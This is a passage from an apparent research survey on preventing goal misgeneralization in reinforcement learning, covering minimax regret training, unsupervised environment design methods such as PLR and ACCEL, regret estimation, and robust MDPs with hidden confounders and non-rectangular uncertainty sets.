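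The problem disappears when the best possible return is the same in every level. If that common value is v, then for any policy

highest regret = v − lowest return

and the policy with the highest worst-case return is also the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The two rules then make the same choice.

Maximin return and minimax regret can also nearly agree when the best returns differ only a little between levels. Let v be the lowest of these best returns. A policy that plays every level perfectly earns at least v everywhere, so a maximin-optimal policy must too. Its regret in any level is therefore at most that level's best return minus v. In Cheese in the Corner, no solvable maze requires more than 128 steps, so the best return in a solvable level lies between 0.999^127, or about 0.88, and 1. If the designer removed all unsolvable levels, a maximin-optimal policy would have a regret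 of at most 0.12. It would have to reach the cheese at least 88% of the time in every level, so it could only rarely miss the cheese by going to the corner instead.

Removing unsolvable levels does not always help this much. In Keys and Chests, each opened chest earns 1 point, so the best return is about 3 in a level with three reachable chests and about 1 in a level with one. If the set contains both levels, a policy that opens only one of the three chests and collects surplus keys instead can still be maximin-optimal.

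### Minimax regret

The minimax regret rule, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage, avoids this difficulty because it compares a policy with the best that anyone could do in the same level. Their Theorem 2 says that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, its average return after training is within ε of the best possible, for any mixture of the levels that the adversary could choose. The argument has four steps:

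1. The policy can see which level it is in, for example because it sees the whole maze. A single policy can therefore follow the best route in every level, and its regret is zero everywhere. The lowest achievable value of the highest regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of this value has a regret of at most ε in every single level.
3. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. Whatever mixture of levels the policy meets later, its average regret is at most ε.
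4. Because one policy can be optimal in all levels at once, average regret equals the gap between the best possible average return and the policy's own. This gap is therefore at most ε.

This argument doesn't use α or the proxy goal. Theorem 2 excludes every kind of large failure within the set of levels, including goal misgeneralization. The policy from Theorem 1 loses more than βC after training, so Theorem 2 rules it out whenever βC is at least ε.

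Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best average return under every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. A designer who wants protection against any change in the mixture therefore has to find a minimax regret policy, whatever method they use. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

However, the same ε is a much stricter requirement in Theorem 2 than in Theorem 1. A policy with an average error of 0.01 can fail completely in one level out of a hundred, while a highest regret of 0.01 allows almost no failure in any level. The theorems compare what the two objectives permit once training has reached a given accuracy. They do not show whether an algorithm can reach that accuracy for regret.

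### Searching for levels with high regret

Researchers call the main family of such algorithms unsupervised environment design. An adversary chooses the training levels while the agent learns, and Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020 that it should choose levels in which the agent's regret is high. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent has a minimax regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that the agent can then solve every solvable level if the rewards also meet certain conditions. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

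The maze experiments compared three training methods.

**Domain randomization** is the standard method. In each round, it trains the agent on new levels drawn from a fixed distribution, so the share of distinguishing levels stays at α.

**Prioritized level replay (PLR)** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the same fixed distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each without training on them, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates. PLR can train on a rare level many times, but only after drawing it from the distribution.

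**ACCEL**, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", does the same and also makes 12 small random edits to each level it has just used for training, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese, so they could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones but could not create the first distinguishing level.

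All three methods trained the agent on the same number of steps, 200 million in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. PLR and ACCEL took about twice as long as domain randomization because they also had to run the agent on levels to estimate regret.

### Estimating what the agent could have achieved

Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own return. The agent's return is easy to measure by letting it play. The best possible return is normally unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods to get a value for it.

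The first estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level during training as the best possible return. This works in any environment but depends on luck. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. An agent that now always goes to the corner but once reached the cheese directly by accident has an estimated regret of 0.98, which is correct. If it has never reached the cheese, the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for an unsolvable level, and the level drops out of the store. When an agent consistently pursues the proxy, the store can therefore lose the levels that would reveal this.

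The second method calculates the exact best return with a path-finding algorithm. For Keys and Chests, this means checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so the researchers used it to simulate a better estimator than current methods provide.

### Results in three kinds of maze

The experiments also included two other environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing levels, and reaching either one ends the episode. The intended goal is the cheese and the proxy is the dish. In this version of Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

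The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The table shows the share at which agents trained with domain randomization began to generalize as intended.

| Environment | Share needed with domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All succeed at 1%, some at smaller shares |
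| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most succeed at shares too small for domain randomization |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeds at much smaller shares, but ACCEL with estimated regret does worse than domain randomization |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

In most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, which supports the regret-based explanation. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based combinations overall.

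According to Theorem 2, the original share α should make no difference. In practice, the adversary found fewer distinguishing levels as α fell, and most methods had a threshold below which their agents learned the proxy. This is because PLR and ACCEL build their stores from levels they have found, and can't replay or copy any others.

ACCEL with estimated regret probably does poorly in Keys and Chests because of the estimator. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom achieves a high return in them by chance, and the highest recorded return understates what is possible. Levels with many chests therefore appear to offer more room for improvement. The adversary fills its store with those levels instead of distinguishing ones, and ACCEL's edits produce more of them.

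### Wrong goal or lost skill

A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agents got lost in unfamiliar mazes. To check this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured two other quantities.

The first was the agents' return on ordinary levels. It was high for all three methods and all training distributions, except in Keys and Chests with α at 100%, where the agents had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

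The second was the return the agents would have earned on distinguishing levels if the proxy had been the reward. This proxy return was high where the intended return was low, so agents that missed the cheese were reaching the corner or the dish, as goal misgeneralization predicts. The evidence from Keys and Chests is less direct because the proxy there is hard to define. The researchers measured the average number of keys an agent carried, since an agent in a level with three chests has no use for more than three keys.

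The Cheese on a Dish experiments also tested how much the outcome depends on which goal is easier to learn. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid showing the cheese's position and six identical grids showing the dish's. With only one dish grid, all methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary chose distinguishing levels about equally often regardless of the number of dish grids.

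Longer training also gives an agent more experience of rare levels, which should reduce the error ε in Theorem 1. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued beyond 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, the gains shrank. Even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Those methods take extra computing time, but far too little to account for this difference.

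### Training for the worst-case return

The researchers tested maximin return by changing the adversary in PLR and ACCEL to keep the levels with the lowest return instead of those with the highest regret. The resulting agents failed on the distinguishing levels in both environments tested, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests.

The agents also failed on ordinary levels, so the experiment shows a loss of capability. It is poor evidence about goals, because an agent that cannot find cheese in the corner has not learned to pursue the corner either.

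A possible reason is that many of the stored levels were unsolvable. In Cheese in the Corner, the share was about 80% under most training distributions and still around half when distinguishing levels were most common. Choosing unsolvable levels was consistent with the adversary's objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agent hardly ever received a reward in these levels and so had nothing to learn from. This practical problem is separate from Theorem 4, since an agent can also fail to learn from solvable levels if it never reaches the cheese.

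*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which simulated robots learned to drive to a target on levels selected for a high failure rate. If every level is solvable and the only outcomes are success and failure, the failure rate is almost the same as regret, and selecting for a high failure rate also selects for a low return. Agents trained this way on solvable levels alone were among the most robust in the study. Applying the same score to all levels, solvable or not, worked badly because it favoured unsolvable ones. These results agree with the calculation above that the two rules nearly coincide when the best returns are nearly equal, although the study did not test for wrong goals.

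### Where the distinguishing levels come from

Theorem 2 covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so it offers no protection if every available level has the cheese in the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the adversary's ability to create distinguishing levels by giving ACCEL different kinds of edit:

- Edits that never moved the cheese, as in the main experiments, let ACCEL make many copies of any distinguishing level it found.
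- Edits that always redrew the cheese's position with the original training probabilities did worse. They could create new distinguishing levels, but when α was small they turned nearly every copy back into an ordinary level.
- A random mixture of these two kinds gave intermediate results.
- Edits that put the cheese in a random place filled the store with distinguishing levels even when α was 0, with either estimator, and prevented goal misgeneralization.

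With the last kind of edit, a designer only has to let the adversary move every object in the maze, and does not have to suspect that the agent prefers the corner. This is easy when a level is a short list of objects. In a more realistic environment, somebody has to decide which features can vary, and any feature they overlook stays fixed. The researchers suggest that simulators and learned models that generate environments could provide more varied levels.

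Distinguishing levels in training can be less varied than those the agent meets later. In another experiment, the training levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did poorly for every region size. The regret-based methods chose the available distinguishing levels more often than chance and in some cases produced agents that generalized to the whole maze. Theorem 2 does not cover this result, because the test included levels that the adversary could not choose.

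The reward must also be correct in distinguishing levels. In the maze, a program checks whether the mouse and the cheese are on the same square, but with a less reliable reward the adversary can magnify a rare error. A reward that is wrong in 0.1% of the original levels may hardly affect ordinary training, but if the adversary raises the share of those levels to 50%, half of the training levels give the wrong reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels, an idea related to planning for several candidate rewards.

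### When the agent cannot tell which level it is in

The first step in the proof of Theorem 2 requires a policy that observes the level. All three maze environments meet this condition because the agent sees the whole maze and every object in it. An agent with a partial view, like the one in CoinRun that saw only the current screen, may face two levels that look the same but require different actions. No policy can then be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable.

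Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to this case with a weaker guarantee. After training, the policy's shortfall is at most ε plus the lowest achievable maximum regret over all levels minus the lowest achievable average regret in the levels the agent meets. If this difference is large, the guarantee still allows a large shortfall.

In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the set of mazes includes two T-shaped ones. The agent has to turn left in one and right in the other, but cannot see which one it is in. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The best the agent can do is guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. The set also contains ordinary mazes, which the agent can see properly and where it can get a return of up to 0.9.

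A policy that guesses in the T-shaped mazes and fails in every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 in the ordinary mazes. Its highest regret is 1, in the T-shaped mazes, and no policy has a lower maximum regret, so it satisfies the minimax regret rule. For an agent that will only meet ordinary mazes, the second term of the extended theorem is 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the whole reward at stake. The policy could be one that runs to a corner and ignores the goal.

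Training also gets stuck. Even after the agent guesses as well as it can in the T-shaped mazes, they still have the highest regret, so the adversary keeps choosing them and the agent stops practising on the mazes where it could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their remedy is to apply the rule repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
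2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in those levels.
3. Find the behaviour that minimizes the highest regret in the remaining levels, without changing what is already fixed.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Each round provably keeps the original minimax regret guarantee and does not worsen the highest regret in the levels not yet used. A round may not reach the lowest regret possible in those levels, because behaviour fixed in earlier rounds can apply there too.

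An algorithm based on this procedure, ReMiDi, did much better than PLR in experiments where some regret was unavoidable. In one, the agent had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. When the correct lever was hidden, both methods did no better than chance, which was the best possible result. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents always chose it, while PLR's agents failed because they had trained almost exclusively on cases where it was hidden. In a simulated walking task, a four-legged robot scored 257 on average with ReMiDi, −50 with PLR and −49 with an adversary that minimized return.

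Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to contain unavoidable regret, which they note has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because current regret estimates are too inaccurate for the adversary to settle on levels with unavoidable regret, so the problem could grow as estimates improve. Their algorithm also requires knowing which observation sequences are possible in each level, which is often impractical.

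Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could repair the guarantee for agents with a partial view. The repair would apply only to levels that the agent can tell apart from those with unavoidable regret.

### Better estimates of regret

Rutherford and colleagues examined whether the usual estimates of regret actually measure it. Both estimates they studied use the agent's value function, which is its prediction of future reward. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded that prediction. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the prediction from the highest return achieved in a level.

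The researchers collected 2,500 levels from the driving task, spread evenly from levels where the robot always failed to levels where it always succeeded. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas true regret in solvable levels falls as the robot succeeds more often. Positive value loss varied so much that it often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. They suspect the value function is at fault, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings has difficulty predicting its return.

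This criticism only partly applies to the maze experiments. The maze estimator resembles maximum Monte Carlo, but it subtracts the return the agent achieved instead of a predicted return. Its weakness is the other term, the best possible return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes regret estimation as a fundamental unsolved problem in the field and warns that errors can direct training towards levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

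Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by learnability instead of regret. They define learnability as p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. Their method outperformed PLR and ACCEL in several environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used the same score.

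Learnability has a drawback as a protection against goal misgeneralization. If an agent always goes to the corner, its success rate in a level with the cheese elsewhere is zero, so the level's learnability is also zero, even though true regret would be close to 1. The score might still work if it selected such levels early in training, while the agent sometimes reached the cheese, but once the agent always goes to the corner, the most informative levels get the lowest scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability for this purpose.

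Neither learnability nor the record of past returns can distinguish a level that the agent fails because it pursues the wrong goal from a level that nobody could solve. Telling them apart requires some independent knowledge of what is possible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses several ways of getting it. The PAIRED algorithm trains a second agent and uses its return as an estimate of the best possible return. FARR trains a new agent on each level separately, which gives better estimates but takes more computing time, so the adversary can examine fewer levels. The paper's own method trains a classifier to predict which versions of a task are feasible, and uses this prediction in place of the best possible return.

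*TRACED* (2025) instead improves an existing estimate, positive value loss, by adding a measure of how badly the agent's model predicts the next state. It proves a tighter limit on the worst-case error if the designer weights this measure correctly. Part of the error remains even then, and a tighter limit does not guarantee a closer estimate in any given level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to become more effective as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare levels in which the agent does badly. Their results with exact regret support this, since ACCEL, the more flexible adversary, did better than PLR. With estimated regret in Keys and Chests, PLR did better, because ACCEL's flexibility made it better at finding levels where the estimate was wrong.

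## Driving and robot tasks with a hidden common cause

In the mazes, the adversary could separate the cheese from the corner because it chose whole levels. When two features occur together because of a hidden common cause, a designer can also target the link between them directly by treating that cause as uncertain. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in simulated driving and robot tasks. Their agents kept most of their performance when a familiar correlation changed, whereas agents trained to withstand random noise often did no better than ordinary ones.

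The experiments are about misleading cues more than wrong goals. The same kind of uncertainty set could protect against a proxy goal only if the hidden cause determined where the intended target appears. Planning with such sets can also be much harder than planning with rectangular ones.

### A cause the agent cannot see

Suppose a self-driving car trains in a city where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Traffic thins at night because of people's daily routines, not the darkness itself, and the car has no sensor for those routines. Statisticians call an unobserved common cause like this a confounder, and the resulting correlation between brightness and traffic spurious. A car that learned to expect empty roads in the dark may drive badly on the night of a festival.

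A state-confounded MDP adds a confounder to an ordinary MDP. It runs for a fixed number of steps T, and its state is a list of numbers, such as the brightness, the number of nearby cars and the car's own speed. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent sees the state s and picks an action a.
2. The environment draws a value c of the confounder from a nominal distribution.
3. Each number in the next state follows its own transition rule, which depends on s, a and c.

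Because c affects several numbers at once, it can make them rise and fall together. The reward depends only on s and a.

In the robust form, an adversary can replace the nominal distribution of c with any distribution within a stated distance of it. The transition rules for each value of c stay fixed. The value of a state is then

V(s) = maximum over π of { average of r(s, a) + minimum over p in 𝒰 of the average of V(s′) }

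where π is a possibly random choice of action, 𝒰 is the set of allowed distributions for c, and s′ is the next state. The adversary picks p separately in each state, but the same p applies to every action there. In effect, the set is s-rectangular.

### A problem that ordinary robust planning gets wrong

Ding and colleagues compare this approach with an ordinary, sa-rectangular robust MDP. Their Theorem 2 concerns a confounder with two values, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and total variation distance. For any horizon T of at least 2 and any confounder radius above ½, there are problems in which the ordinary robust policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 below that of the best policy for the uncertain confounder, whatever radius the ordinary planner uses.

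This existence result rests on one constructed problem and does not show how common such problems are. In that problem, the agent collects 1 point at the start, makes a single choice, and then stays in the state it reaches for the remaining T − 1 steps. The table gives its reward for each of those steps.

| | Confounder is 0 | Confounder is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 |

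In the nominal model, the confounder is always 0, so action 0 always earns the reward. An ordinary robust planner considers the two actions separately. Its adversary can send the agent to a state with no value after either action, which lowers the value of action 0 but never raises the value of action 1. The planner therefore chooses action 0 at every radius below 1. At a radius of exactly 1, the two actions tie, and the theorem holds only if the planner still picks action 0.

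An adversary that controls only the confounder cannot spoil both actions at once, so an agent that picks between them by coin toss gets half of the remaining reward whatever the adversary does. With T = 101 and a confounder radius of 0.75, the worst-case return is 51 for the coin toss and 26 for action 0. The difference of 25 is well above T/8, about 12.6.

The published proof has a gap for radii between ½ and ¾. The adversary in the proof moves three quarters of the probability from one value of the confounder to the other, which requires a radius of at least ¾. At a radius of 0.6, the difference in this example is only 10. Setting the nominal probabilities of the two values to ¾ and ¼ would restore the bound for every radius above ½, but the ordinary planner's actions would then tie at any radius of ¾ or more.

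The ordinary planner goes wrong because it ignores the link between the two actions' outcomes. Ho and colleagues note that keeping such links within a state typically produces better policies, for example when the designer estimates the uncertainty set from data.

### Swapping parts of states

A designer rarely knows what the confounder is or which correlations it produces. Ding and colleagues therefore imitate a change in the confounder by altering recorded data. Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method for continuous actions such as steering:

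1. The agent acts in the training environment, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. In a chosen share of the stored samples, the algorithm picks one number in the state at random and replaces it with the same number from another sample.
3. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward that would follow from the altered state and the recorded action.
4. SAC trains the agent on a mixture of real and altered samples.

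For step 2, the algorithm looks for a sample that differs a lot in the selected number and little in everything else. It picks the one with the largest value of

(difference in the selected number)² / (sum of squared differences in all the other numbers)

In the Lift task, a robot arm must pick up a cube that is green on the left side of the table and red on the right. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1 and the algorithm has to change the colour of a green cube at 0.4. A red cube at 0.6 scores 1/0.2² = 25, and a red cube at 0.9 scores 1/0.5² = 4. The algorithm copies the colour of the nearer one, which creates a red cube at 0.4, on the left side, where red cubes never appeared.

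The model in step 3 includes a causal graph, a table that records whether each input affects each output. Training penalizes links between inputs and outputs, so the model tends to drop those it does not need for accurate predictions. If colour has no effect on how a cube moves, the model should learn to ignore it.

RSC-SAC trains the agent for good average performance on a more varied set of samples. It does not use an adversary to search for the worst distribution of the confounder, so it solves the robust problem only approximately.

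The method worked well when it altered about 20% to 70% of the samples. Altering 1% gave no protection, and altering more than 80% harmed performance in both the training and test environments. These shares are not comparable with the 2% of moved coins in CoinRun, because each alteration changes one randomly chosen number in the state. A state in Lift has 50 numbers, so altering half of the samples changes any particular number in only about 1% of samples.

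### Results in eight tasks

Ding and colleagues found no existing benchmark for this problem, so they built four driving tasks in the Carla simulator and four robot-arm tasks in the Robosuite simulator. The test environments reversed or broke a pattern that had held throughout training. In the table, a score of 1 is the average reward of plain SAC in the unchanged environment. The noise-trained agents learned from states with added Gaussian or uniform noise, and their scores appear in that order.

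| Task | Pattern in training | Change in the test | Plain SAC | Noise-trained | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Busy roads by day, empty roads in the evening | Reversed | 0.56 | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | Another car always speeds up | It slows down to block the agent | 0.13 | 0.16, 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 0.47, 0.60 | 1.04 |
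| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | Reversed | 0.63 | 0.53, 0.39 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green cubes on the left, red on the right | Reversed | 0.58 | 0.31, 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33, 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | The slant of a dirty patch matches the side a cube is on | Reversed | 0.16 | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Door | Near doors have low handles, far doors high ones | Reversed | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.10 | 0.61 |

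RSC-SAC had the highest average score in every task. It lost little in the unchanged environments, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06.

The noise-trained agents did clearly worse than plain SAC in Crossing and CarType, and one of them also did worse in Lift. Their training did help against random noise, the kind of change it was meant for. With mild noise added to Lift, plain SAC scored 0.77 and an agent trained with the same amount of noise scored 0.96. But a little noise does not turn a green cube on the left into a red one, so training never includes the combination used in the test.

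Another baseline, ATLA, trains the agent against an adversary that chooses the most harmful small changes to the agent's observations. It scored 0.28 in Door and 0.29 in Wipe, better than plain SAC but far below RSC-SAC.

The step that imitates a change in the confounder explains only part of the improvement. When Ding and colleagues removed it, the score in Behavior fell from 1.02 to 0.66, still far above plain SAC's 0.13. Removing the causal graph lowered the score to 0.51. Penalizing a plain agent for using many inputs also improved its performance in tasks where one of the correlated features was irrelevant, such as colour in Lift, but not in tasks where both features mattered, such as Stack.

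The comparison with robust MDPs is limited because the noise-trained agents only roughly approximate them. Nobody in this study solved a robust MDP with a large uncertainty set around each transition. The states were also lists of only 12 to 110 numbers. In a camera image, a cube's colour is spread over many pixels, and swapping one pixel would hardly change what the image shows. Ding and colleagues suggest that generative models could first separate an image into meaningful parts.

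They also acknowledge that a swap can break a real causal link. For example, if a state lists both a cube's position and its distance from the gripper, changing only one produces an impossible state.

### Misleading cues and wrong goals

The tests measured return, which cannot show what an agent was trying to do. In Lift, an agent might reach left whenever it sees green. It would fail the shifted test while still trying to lift the cube, because it would be wrong about where the cube is. The researchers also did not measure return on a candidate proxy, which is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues told wrong goals from lost skill in the mazes.

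The method could address goal misgeneralization only if the hidden cause determined where the proxy and the intended target appear. Suppose that in Cheese in the Corner a confounder determines where the cheese goes: in the corner if it is 0, and in a random place if it is 1. The confounder is always 0 in training, but the designer allows a total variation radius of 0.5.

Worst-case return now clearly separates the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. As reported earlier, walls make about 18% of levels unsolvable when the cheese is in the corner and 7% when it is in a random place, so a policy that seeks the cheese succeeds in at least 82% of levels, whatever the adversary does. A policy that goes to the corner succeeds in 82% of levels when the confounder is 0 and almost none when it is 1, so its worst-case success rate is about 41%.

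A total variation set of the same radius around the choice of level would not separate the two policies, because its adversary could add unsolvable levels until both succeeded in only 32% of levels. An adversary that controls only the cheese's position cannot add unsolvable levels, so the designer can tell the policies apart without using regret. But the designer has to suspect in advance that the cheese's position might change.

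The swapping algorithm would not be enough here, because it can only recombine values that occur in the data. If the cheese is always in the same corner, swapping its position between samples changes nothing.

In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish occupy the same square but appear in many different places, so a swap could separate them. However, the algorithm would have to predict the reward in the altered state. If the cheese and the dish always coincide in training, a model that rewards reaching the dish fits the data as well as one that rewards reaching the cheese. CoinRun's rewards could not separate its two goals for the same reason. The penalty on links does not help, since both models need the same number of links. The altered samples could therefore train the agent to pursue the dish. A simulator that computes the true reward after each swap would avoid this problem.

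### When one cause affects many states

In Ding and colleagues' model, the confounder can change at every step, but many real causes last longer. A festival affects traffic all evening, and a patient's genes affect every stage of a treatment. If one unknown cause stays fixed and affects transitions in several states, the uncertainty set is usually not rectangular.

Suppose a driver has to cross two districts, exactly one of which is holding a festival. Crossing a district takes 10 minutes normally and 30 minutes during a festival, so the trip takes 40 minutes wherever the festival is. A ring road always takes 50 minutes. A rectangular set also includes an impossible case in which both districts hold festivals and the trip takes 60 minutes. A robust planner that uses this set therefore takes the ring road, although it is 10 minutes slower in every possible case.

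An impossible world in which every policy does badly can also hide the difference between two goals, because the worst case may no longer depend on which goal a policy pursues. Unsolvable mazes made all policies look alike in the same way.

Some shared causes do not lead to overcautious plans. In some factor models, each transition is a known mixture of a few factors, and each factor is an uncertain distribution over next states. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can choose each factor independently and rewards do not depend on the next state, making the uncertainty set rectangular does not change the worst-case return of any memoryless policy. This is because making a factor lead to the least valuable states is the adversary's most harmful choice wherever that factor appears. The festival is different because moving it into one district clears the other.

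Real factors often fail to meet this condition. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of patients whose progress depends on their genetic background, demographic characteristics and physiology. Uncertainty about one of these factors is typically related to uncertainty about the others, and their effects on a patient's progress may not be additive. Estimating a model from data can also link the uncertainty in different states. A confidence region often limits the total error across all transitions, so a large error in one state reduces the error allowed in others.

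### The difficulty of exact solutions

An uncertainty set that keeps these links is non-rectangular, which rules out the ordinary robust method. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that no Bellman update for such sets is guaranteed to shrink the error in every round.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even when there are only two possible transition rules, as there would be with a single hidden cause that has two values and stays fixed. The worst case of any given policy is still easy to compute, because a planner only has to calculate the policy's cost under each rule and take the larger one.

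The proof uses the well-known puzzle of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum. Suppose the numbers are 7, 5, 4 and 2. The agent goes through four stages, one for each number, and picks action A or B in each. Under the first rule, A carries a penalty equal to that stage's number and B carries none. The second rule swaps the two. The policy's total penalty is therefore the sum of the numbers where it picks A under the first rule, and the sum of the rest under the second. The lowest possible worst-case total is 9, half the sum of the list, and a policy reaches it only by splitting the numbers evenly, here into 7 + 2 and 5 + 4. With a long list, no known method is guaranteed to find such a split quickly.

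An agent that tosses a coin at every stage would also have an expected cost of 9 under both rules, without solving the puzzle. Li therefore constructs a second problem that adds a cost for random choices, and proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent may randomize.

He also gives an example in which a policy is worse than the best one but better than all similar policies. Methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck at such a policy. This matters for neural networks, which usually learn this way. An ordinary MDP with a known transition rule has no such policies.

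Both hardness results concern agents without memory. In the example with four numbers, an agent with memory could tell after the first stage which rule applies and avoid all later costs. But a policy that depends on the whole history can require storage that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Researchers have developed several methods for linked sets despite these obstacles. In their review of the field, Wang and Si mention one that finds a policy's true worst case over a general linked set but requires significant computation. Another evaluates policies quickly, but only for a particular family of sets.

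A designer can also choose a simpler kind of link. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the adversary may depart from the nominal transition rule at most k times in an episode. Dynamic programming works again if the state includes the number of departures so far. In the festival example with k = 1, an adversary that slows the first district must leave the second alone, so the planner correctly expects a worst case of 40 minutes. The method requires the agent to know when a departure has happened, and Grand-Clément points out that seeing the next state is often not enough to tell.

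### Learning about the hidden cause during a task

Wang and Si study how an agent that runs indefinitely and aims for a high average reward can learn which transition rule applies. As in a standard robust MDP, the adversary can never change the rule. They prove that a policy is robust-optimal if, under every rule in the set, it learns well enough for its average reward to approach the best possible. This result holds however the states are linked.

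The result depends on the agent being able to recover from its early choices. Wang and Si assume, roughly, that it can get back to every state that matters in the long run. They also construct a problem without such a condition, in which every policy keeps losing reward at a steady rate under some rule.

Even when learning succeeds, the learner can perform poorly at first. Wang and Si therefore propose a policy that starts by assuming the worst transition rule in the set and keeps testing this assumption against what it observes. It switches to a general learning method only if the assumption fails the test. This keeps its total expected shortfall, relative to the robust average, within a fixed limit however long it runs.

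Only the transition rule is uncertain in this model, so the agent can learn where the festival is, but it cannot learn from the procedure whether the designer wanted the cheese or the dish.

An agent cannot identify some hidden causes in time to adapt to them. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts all sizes. After a few movements, the robot can work out how strongly its motors respond, but it cannot determine the peg's size within a single attempt. It should therefore adapt to its motors and choose the farther box if the peg might be large.

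Xie and colleagues train one policy for many uncertainty sets, so that it can act more cautiously when more is uncertain. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a set of possible values for the hidden factors. Several neural networks then estimate the true values from what has happened so far. The average of their estimates becomes the centre of a new set, and the spread of the estimates becomes its width. The policy takes the current state and this set as inputs.

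Training maximizes conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of the possible values, rather than the strict worst-case return. If α is 0.1, only the worst tenth counts. As α approaches 0, the measure approaches maximin return, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary average. In a range of simulated control tasks, this method performed better in the worst case in new environments than earlier methods that relied only on robust training or only on identifying the hidden factors.

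Xie and colleagues allow the hidden factors to affect the reward as well as the transitions, so in principle one of them could determine which goal is correct. But the networks that estimate these factors learn from training environments in which the designer has recorded every factor's true value, so they cannot estimate a factor the designer did not think to record. An unnoticed link between a proxy and the intended goal is likely to depend on such a factor.

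## Reward uncertainty around a given proxy reward

In most of the uncertainty sets above, the adversary could change the transition rule but not the reward. A designer can instead fix the transition rule and treat the reward as uncertain. This looks closer to goal misgeneralization, because a proxy goal is itself a reward function, and a set of reward functions might contain it.

Two kinds of reward set start from a proxy reward supplied by the designer. A norm ball contains every reward function within a fixed distance of the proxy, while a correlated set contains every reward function that correlates with the proxy to a given degree during familiar behaviour. Both can make an agent more cautious, but neither determines which goal is right when two goals conflict.

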